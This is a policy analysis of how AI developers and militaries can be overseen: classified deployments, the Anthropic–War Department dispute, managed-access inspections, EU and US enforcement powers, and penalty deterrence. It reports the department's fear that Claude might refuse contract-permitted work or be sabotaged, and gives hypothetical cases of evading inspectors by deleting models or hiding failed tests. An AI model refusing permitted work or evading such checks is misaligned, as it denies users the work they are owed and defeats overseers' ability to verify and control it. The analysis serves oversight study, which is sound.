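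On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its associated guidance, and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The old guidance had listed forbidden uses of AI and required agencies to keep an inventory of the riskiest permitted ones. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a policy for national security systems with "implementation and reporting requirements". The policy is supposed to match the civilian rules as far as "appropriate". A classified annex was due by the same date, so the public cannot read all of the rules.

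The memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires them to test systems for reliability and security. But it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and creates no independent body to check them. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from a privacy group, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The White House says the change removes "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while rivals deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight.

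### Why state law hardly reaches federal facilities

California cannot fill the gap. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides state law, and a state may not regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress agrees. A state also may not single out federal contractors. In 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for contractors' workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation, because the law applied only to people working for the federal government.

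A state law that treats all developers alike has a better chance of binding a contractor. California's Senate Bill 53 does this, so selling to the military does not obviously exempt a company. But the state could not force the company's staff to reveal classified information, and it could not give its own inspectors access to a military base. The Act also allows developers to redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy permits and keep the unredacted text for five years, though a Californian official without clearance might never be able to read it.

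### One model on two networks

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer from the earlier examples, sells public access to a 500-billion-parameter model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tarn also supplies a copy to the US War Department through a cloud contractor. The department fine-tunes this copy on 100 billion tokens of classified text, which takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.25% of the original training compute.

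The court's account of Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude for national security users, shows how such an arrangement can work. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful use. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. If Tarn had the same arrangement, the two versions would compare as follows:

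| Duty or check | Public version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Apply if Tarn offers the model in the EU | Probably lapse, if the use is exclusively for defence or entirely outside the EU |
| California's transparency report | Tarn publishes one | Arguably still due, since Tarn made the model available to a third party, but with redactions |
| California's incident reports | Due 15 days after discovery | May still be due, but Tarn would probably never discover the incident |
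| Limits on use | Tarn can block requests or close an account | Tarn has only its contract |
| Testing before use | Tarn and any outside evaluators it admits | The department and its cloud providers |

The public version could still provide evidence about the classified version. The AI Office might examine the original model, and anyone with an account could test what it can do. The classified copy is probably at least as capable in most areas. But its refusals might be completely different, because removing refusals is one reason to adapt a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

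A cleared examiner would have one advantage over someone checking a developer's internal model. According to the court, a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and a new version has to be tested before it completely replaces the old one. The examiner could therefore record a hash of the weights that passed the tests and compare it with a hash of the weights in use a year later. The stored risk scores would also help the examiner choose which conversations to read, but somebody with the right clearance would have to ask for them.

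### Overseers with clearances

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes two black boxes in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first is the AI itself, because even its operators cannot fully explain its outputs. The second is national security secrecy, which hides how officials use the AI. An overseer with a security clearance can learn how officials use the AI and still not understand how it produces its outputs.

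| Overseer | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies | Classified records and staff, with subpoena powers | The president can dismiss them, and the defence secretary can stop some inquiries |
| Congressional committees | Secret briefings, testimony and budgets | They have few technical staff and may not know what to ask |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Spending, contracts and management | It has limited access to intelligence work |
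| Internal military review | Plans for a weapon before anyone uses it | The reviewers answer to the people who want the weapon |
| Cleared evaluators | The model itself | The agency decides what they test and who reads the results |

Inspectors general come closest to replacing an outside regulator. They can inspect without a company's invitation, and they report to Congress as well as to their agency. If the defence secretary blocks an inquiry to protect national security, the inspector general must tell Congress. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials. The risk of dismissal might make an inspector general hesitate to investigate a favoured AI programme.

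GAO is better at finding weak management than at judging a particular classified system. In 2023, it reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, a useful finding that it could make without seeing any prompts.

The main internal military check is Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The department can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive covers weapons, so an AI model that summarises intelligence for a commander could influence a strike without being reviewed under it. The June memorandum ordered that the directive be updated by 3 September and re-examined every year.

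Evaluators may become more consistent, because the June memorandum directed defence and intelligence officials to produce standard testing methods within 120 days. But the tests it describes mainly check whether a system is secure and works as intended. A surveillance tool could pass them all and still be illegal to use on a particular person.

Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest national security uses of AI as American law regulates covert action, which the president must approve and report to congressional committees. At least a few legislators would then know that a programme existed. The rules would be harder to apply to AI, because a covert operation is usually a distinct event that somebody decides to begin, whereas a general-purpose model may handle thousands of tasks a day across a department. Much would also depend on the definition of a risky use, which the officials seeking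 approval would apply themselves. Supporters of faster adoption would add that approvals would cause delays in a war. That is a serious objection to requiring approval for each use, but a much weaker one to telling committees about a new type of use afterwards.

### Contract terms and the Anthropic dispute

Deeks also considers checks from outside government, including from the technology companies that supply it. A supplier knows its model well and can refuse to sell it or attach conditions to the sale. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the War Department tested how effective such conditions are.

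The department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The contract allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition, and the court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an analyst had broken the terms, the company would have needed someone inside to report it.

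In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or to treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

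Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March.

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The department had argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during an operation, but the court found that the company could not alter or shut down a deployed model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government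 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), which was still open in November.

The government's case relied on Deeks's first black box, the opacity of AI models. Its lawyers argued in July that the models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At the appeals court's hearing in May, one judge called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the department's own tests cannot reveal what a model might do, an inspector general or cleared evaluator running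 similar tests would be unlikely to do much better. The government conceded in the California case that its argument about opacity would also apply to every other supplier's models.

There is a good democratic argument against letting suppliers set limits, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes for the America First Policy Institute that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". On this view, Anthropic was free to decline the business. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law does not yet address what the technology can do, and secret uses rarely come before a judge.

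Outsiders cannot confirm that the contract terms helped detect any misuse. A supplier that cannot see prompts has few ways to check compliance with its terms except by asking how its technology is used. When an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor how Anthropic's technology had been used in a military operation, the department cited the question as evidence of hostility, although Anthropic took no action and later confirmed that it had no objection. Other suppliers will now be more careful about asking such questions.

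Because of the terms, Congress and the public learned that the department wanted no contractual bar on two controversial uses, which a secret programme might never have revealed. But future contracts are less likely to contain such terms. A January memorandum by Hegseth requires "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts, and Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system or prevent its use. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate that policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Hegseth also told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

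### Managed access in other treaties

An inspector general cannot help when the facility belongs to a rival state. A partial solution from arms control is managed access, in which inspectors enter a secret site but the host controls what they see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, including a military base. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to entering only some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation.

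Nuclear inspectors have similar arrangements. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol, a state can protect sensitive information as long as the agency can obtain credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear activity. The United States accepted the protocol but excluded activities of direct national security significance. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads while covers hid the design. They carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in 2020.

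Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention has worked well for declared items but poorly for suspected violations. By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles, over 70,000 tonnes. But Syria's 2013 declaration was incomplete, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A state that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

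Delay is another problem. In 2012 the nuclear agency asked to visit a building at Iran's Parchin military complex where it suspected weapons research had taken place. It did not get access until 2015, and it reported that Iran's alterations to the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

### When the secret is the data

Managed access works best when the host's secrets are separate from the evidence an inspector needs. An inspector can confirm that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning how the factory makes its legal product. In a data centre, the inspector needs to examine the weights, code and data, which are also what the host most wants to hide. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists computers among the things a host may conceal.

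| Managed-access measure | Equivalent at a data centre | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cover equipment but let inspectors count it | Hide screens and cabling while inspectors count chips | The count does not show what the chips did |
| Let inspectors pick buildings at random | Let them pick racks at random | The operator can move work to other racks |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Run an agreed program that outputs only "pass" or "fail" | Both sides have to trust the program and the hardware |
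| Watch vehicles leaving the site | Record data leaving through the network | A valuable result can be very small |

Random inspections work less well for AI models than for equipment that is hard to move. Suppose a site has 100 rooms, five of which contain forbidden equipment. If inspectors choose 20 rooms at random, they have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five. That chance of detection holds for chemical reactors, which nobody can move overnight. But if the five rooms contain a forbidden AI model, the operator can delete it from any chosen room before the inspectors arrive.

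Delay also helps the operator. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site. Chemicals often leave traces that survive a hurried clean-up, but in that time a host could move nearly 5,000 one-terabyte AI models over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, or erase them. Inspectors would therefore need records that began long before their visit, such as hashes that the operator could not change afterwards.

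The closest precedent for computing is the information barrier. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment that would measure a sealed container of weapons material and show only a green or red light. They never put it into regular use. The host feared that the device might leak secrets, and the inspectors feared that the host might have rigged the light. The trusted clusters that researchers propose for re-running AI workloads face the same problem with more complicated equipment.

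Managed access is more promising for some AI rules than others. Two militaries might let inspectors count chips at a declared site, or use a slow power meter to look for signs of large-scale training, because neither method exposes much about operations. Checking a rule about what a model may do in battle would require them to reveal targets, plans and weaknesses, and both seem very unlikely to agree to that.

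### The US and Chinese statements on human control

The newest commitment between the United States and China is of this harder kind. On 20 November 2026, the day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

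China's account was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Voice of America reported in November that the military agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement also has no written provisions for verification.

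In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower and clearer version, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). It covered one type of weapon and one decision, though it did not provide for inspections either. Bessent's version covers far more but leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, so an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in ten minutes could count as involved even if a machine chose every target.

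An outside observer could not easily tell whether an officer had considered a strike carefully or approved it by reflex, because the missile and its flight would look the same. The evidence would be in the command system's logs, which neither military would show the other and which the side under suspicion could edit. After an accident, one government could ask the other for an explanation through the AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), but it would have little means of checking the answer.

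## Compelling access and penalising violations

A company that refuses to let an inspector in has less protection than a government does, because a regulator or court can punish it. What an authority can compel depends on the law it applies. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, officials can demand a model's weights but have no right to enter the building where the developer trained it.

### The Commission's powers over model developers

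The AI Act gives the Commission three main powers over developers of general-purpose models, as the European Commission's pages on *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out. It can request information, access to a model to evaluate it, and measures such as extra safeguards or the model's withdrawal from the market. The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with these requests.

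*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026, contains the final procedural rules. The Commission may request access to a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the developer's own employees can use. It may also require the developer to turn off logging of what the evaluators do, which would make it harder for a dishonest developer to recognise the tests and prepare for them.

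In April, CCIA Europe (2026), a technology trade association, objected that the draft of these rules granted "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate access". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, supported the broad access. The final version keeps weights and hosting infrastructure on the list but requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A developer could therefore argue that the Commission does not need the weights just to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

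In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. CCIA Europe wanted a stricter test that required evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but the final rules do not include it.

A withdrawal order works best against a model that customers reach through the developer's own servers. If the developer has published the weights, other people will keep their copies. It is also unclear whether withdrawing a model from the market stops the developer's own staff from using it.

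### Whether officials can enter the premises

The Commission has no power to enter a developer's premises to check compliance with the rules for models. Neither Articles 91 to 93 of the Act nor the procedural rules mention entry. The procedural rules list access to "infrastructure" as a way of reaching the model. Even if an official read that term to include the machine hall, rules of this kind cannot add a power that the Act lacks.

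An indirect route has existed since July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. For these systems, officials may enter the company's business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with police if necessary. In countries that require a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether it is necessary.

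Officials can use this power only to enforce the duties for AI systems, many of which do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an inspection would mostly concern banned practices and transparency, such as whether a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine. Officials could not properly use such an inspection as a pretext to search for an undeclared training run. But if they found evidence of one by chance, the AI Office could probably use it, because the amendment allows the Office to use what it collects for any purpose of the AI Act.

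The power also applies only within the EU. Officials could enter the Dublin office of Tarn, the imaginary developer, but not its data centre in the United States. Even in Dublin, sealing a room would not protect files that an engineer elsewhere could delete. The AI Office can therefore order a company to preserve its data, and would be wise to do so before inspectors arrive.

Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* described the inspection powers in an earlier draft of the amendment as comparable to those the Commission already had under competition law.

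| Law | Demand documents | Question staff | Enter premises | Take a product off the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | Yes | No express power | No | Yes |
| AI Act, systems built on a company's own model | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, in the EU | Yes |
| EU competition law | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Yes, including homes with a court's permission | It can order a company to end the infringement |
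| Digital Services Act, for very large platforms and search engines | Yes | Yes, during an inspection | Yes | Only temporarily, through a national court |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Yes, under oath | No, without consent | Through a court order or settlement |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Through the attorney general's general powers | Through the same powers | No | No express power |

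Competition officials can arrive unannounced because companies that fix prices tend to hide the evidence. The same reasoning applies to a developer that conceals a model. But the Commission cannot use these powers to enforce the AI Act, only to investigate suspected breaches of competition law, such as an agreement between developers to divide up customers.

### Warrants in the United States

American regulators usually need either consent or a warrant to inspect the private parts of a business. The Supreme Court applied this rule to fire inspections in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) and to workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). An inspection warrant is easier to get than a criminal one, because the agency can show that it chose the company under a neutral plan instead of showing that the company has probably broken the law. The plan could, for example, draw names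 at random from a register of developers.

Inspectors may not need a warrant in a "closely regulated" industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court let police search a yard that dismantled cars, because a statute limited when and where they could search and what they could look for. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had treated only four industries this way: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels. AI developers would probably not qualify either, since California has regulated them under Senate Bill 53 only since January 2026.

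These cases only limit inspection powers that a legislature has already granted, and Senate Bill 53 grants none. To enter a data centre, California would need the company's consent, a new statute or a criminal investigation. Prosecutors who suspect a crime, such as illegal chip exports, can ask a judge for an ordinary search warrant but must show probable cause.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

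The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over records without entering their premises. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported in October that it had done this to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the agency sent the demands on 14 October, and each was over 50 pages long. They cover documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and marketing materials.

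The marketing materials matter because the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its records showed that they often failed, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers, without relying on any law about AI. The argument would be much weaker if the model were unreleased and the company had promised consumers nothing about it.

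On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received such demands too (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could impose significant costs and change how it designs its models. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the agency (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

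A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If it refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can hold the company in contempt if it defies the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. Instead, it often settles the case with an order that lasts 20 years, and can then seek over $50,000 for each violation of that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The FTC can also have models deleted, as in a 2021 settlement that required the photo app Everalbum to delete algorithms developed with users' photos.

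### Trade secrets

A developer normally cannot refuse a valid demand just because the documents contain trade secrets, but it can insist that the authority protect them. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe the owner compensation if it publishes data it had promised to keep confidential.

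The Constitution limits state laws in the same way. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. A law that gave California's officials confidential access to a developer's training methods would be easier to defend in court than one that made the developer publish them.

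Secrets also complicate showing an accused company the evidence against it. Under the European Commission's rules for cases about AI models, outside lawyers and experts hired by the company can read the full documents, while the company itself usually gets versions with other firms' secrets removed. If the Commission built a case against OpenAI on Hugging Face's server logs, OpenAI's outside experts could read the full logs, but the OpenAI engineers who best understood the agents might not be able to. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft from October would set similar terms for cases about AI systems.

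### The penalties in the statutes

| Law | Maximum penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act, withholding information, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model, ignoring a requested measure |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | $1 million per violation | Missing documents, false statements about catastrophic risk, unreported incidents, breaking the developer's own safety framework |
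| New York, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Much the same as California |
| US export controls, civil | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, per violation | Exporting or transferring chips without a required licence, among other breaches |
| US export controls, criminal | $1 million per violation, and 20 years in prison for individuals | Wilful violations |

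The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single ceiling of 3% of turnover or €15 million for fines, and expressly covers refusals to provide information or access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) instead puts the penalty for refusing information at 1% or €7.5 million. Those figures match a separate provision on false information about AI systems, which may explain the discrepancy.

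Some models are not yet exposed to these fines. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

A $1 million penalty is tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). That is $1 million every eight minutes. The growth rates in the same article imply revenue of about $33 billion for the first three quarters. If fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, the year's total would be about $50 billion, and 3% of that would be $1.5 billion.

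The EU ceiling depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so the timing of a fine matters for a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that quarter was typical of 2025, the Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $170 million in December 2026. If it waited until January, when the ceiling would depend on 2026 turnover, it could fine Anthropic up to about nine times as much.

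### When a penalty deters

A company that cared only about money would break a rule whenever it expected to gain more than it lost. To deter such a company, an authority needs:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation

Suppose Tarn, which has annual revenue of $2 billion, could gain $30 million by hiding a failed safety test and releasing its model early. Suppose also that an order to withdraw the model from the EU would cost it $90 million in profit.

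| Consequence for Tarn | Cost | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| A repeat violation in New York | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| Maximum EU fine | $60 million | Over 50% |
| Maximum EU fine and withdrawal | $150 million | Over 20% |

Even if detection were certain, the state penalties would be too small to deter Tarn unless a court counted dozens of separate violations. Whether the EU fine would deter Tarn depends heavily on the chance of detection. In an earlier example, 20 employees knew about a secret training run, and there was a 64% chance that at least one would report it. If the same odds applied here and every report led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about $38 million, enough to deter Tarn. If a well-publicised dismissal cut the chance to 18%, the expected fine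 would fall to $11 million and Tarn would profit from cheating.

Real companies also worry about their reputations, lawsuits and losing staff, so a small penalty can have some effect. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the AI Act requires fines to be proportionate.

Export law addresses the problem of size by tying the penalty to the transaction. A thousand H100s cost roughly $30 million, so selling them illegally could bring a civil penalty of $60 million. If the dealer's profit was $3 million, a 5% chance of paying that penalty would be enough to deter the sale. Epoch AI's median assumption was that 25% of chip smuggling is discovered, yet smuggling is still common, likely in part because a front company with few assets can close before anyone collects the penalty. Prison is a more serious threat to the company's owners, but only if they are in a country that will arrest them.

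Fines are easier to collect from established companies. In 2023 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to the Chinese company Huawei. The bureau said the fine was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales. A penalty of twice the profit deters only if the chance of paying it is above 50%.

### Making refusal a violation

A developer with something to hide will compare the penalty for refusing access with the penalty for what inspectors would find. If Christoph's figures were right, Tarn could withhold its test records, face a fine of at most $20 million, and avoid a possible $60 million fine for what they contained. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for both, so Tarn has less to gain by refusing. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that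 a refused request, a misleading answer or a blocked evaluation "is finable on its own".

This means the authority only has to prove that it made a lawful request and that the developer did not comply by the deadline, rather than prove the hidden violation. The law must also require developers to keep the relevant records, since Tarn could otherwise truthfully answer that it had none.

A single fine may still be worth paying to keep a valuable secret. For AI systems, the July amendment adds daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Tarn's turnover averages about $5.5 million a day, so it would owe up to $274,000 for every day it kept inspectors out. Even at the maximum rate, these penalties would take 219 days to reach $60 million. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them on model developers.

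Companies need some protection against careless or abusive demands. Article 91 requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any fine, and American companies can challenge a subpoena in court before handing anything over. These reviews take time, so they work best if the company must preserve its data in the meantime.

### Small staffs and ambiguous evidence

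The unit that uses the EU's new powers had 36 people when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's autumn study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks to cover one question at a cooperating company. Ten such studies at once would occupy 25 of the 36. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

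The July amendment gave the AI Office more to supervise. The amendment's preamble calls for "adequate" resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but it must pay its investigators long before it wins a case.

Ambiguous evidence lowers the chance of a penalty even after somebody reports a violation. There is a 64% chance that one of Tarn's employees speaks up, but if the authority can prove only half of the cases it hears about, the chance of a penalty falls to 32%. The expected EU fine then falls to $19 million, which no longer deters Tarn. Technical evidence, such as a gap in a cluster's compute accounts, is often ambiguous.

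The Commission must also give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. Its cases under the Digital Services Act suggest that the whole process can take years. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, €120 million, in December 2025. Developers could release and replace several generations of AI models in that time. In cases about AI models, the Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

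### Foreign companies and dependence

Foreign developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must appoint a representative there, which gives the Commission someone to send its demands to. But the Commission's main leverage is the developer's European sales. A foreign company with no customers or assets in Europe could ignore a fine and would lose no sales from a withdrawal order.

The developer's home government may also retaliate. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If tariffs would harm Europe more than a violation did, the Commission might settle for a promise of better behaviour, which it can make binding.

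Authorities often need access or expertise that comes from the companies they regulate. The Commission sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, for months before the company agreed in June to share it. When the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The safeguard is sensible, but the people with the most experience testing frontier models often gained it by working with the companies that build them.

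### Federal attempts to override state law

American states also face opposition from the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Congress has been reluctant to pass one, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

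The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the pending House bill, still want national standards. One strong federal regulator could be better than several weak state ones, particularly if it could impose larger fines and read classified evidence. But if Congress overrode the state laws before a federal agency had staff and procedures ready, nobody could penalise a developer for a false risk report in the meantime. Even the prospect of an override weakens the state laws, because a company that expects them to disappear has less reason to spend money on complying.

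### Responding to violations by states

No court can order a government to stop a secret training run in the way that it can order a company. Other states have to respond themselves, and because their evidence will often be uncertain, it makes sense to start with mild steps that they can easily reverse. They might:

1. ask for an explanation in private
2. demand an inspection or more data
3. suspend some cooperation, such as data sharing or chip sales
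4. impose wider sanctions
5. disable the data centre, which the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow if nothing else worked.

The stronger the response, the more evidence it needs. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival is breaking a treaty. A power meter then raises an alarm that sounds in 80% of violations and in 5% of honest cases. The chance of a violation rises to:

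(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 46%

That is enough to justify asking for an inspection, but a poor basis for sanctions. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to about 93%.

Mild responses do not always restore compliance. In 2023 the United States found that Russia was violating the New START nuclear treaty by refusing inspections. It responded by withholding some treaty data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia complied, but inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

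States also have to agree on who judges the evidence. In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency's staff report the facts, and a board of 35 governments decides whether they amount to non-compliance. The board found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, and the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran 15 months later, in December 2006. In that time, a state with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could complete about 15 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty, can also veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves.

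Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, no country could veto the return of sanctions. If one of the other parties reported a serious breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a veto of that vote would bring them back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. An AI treaty could use the same design, for example by cutting off chip sales unless a panel of other countries cleared the accused state. The United States and China would probably resist a rule they could not block, and either could reject its result.

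Britain is seeking a looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, but it has no inspectors or court, and its declarations are not legally binding. Enforcing the compact would therefore require national laws, and Britain does not yet have such a law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).
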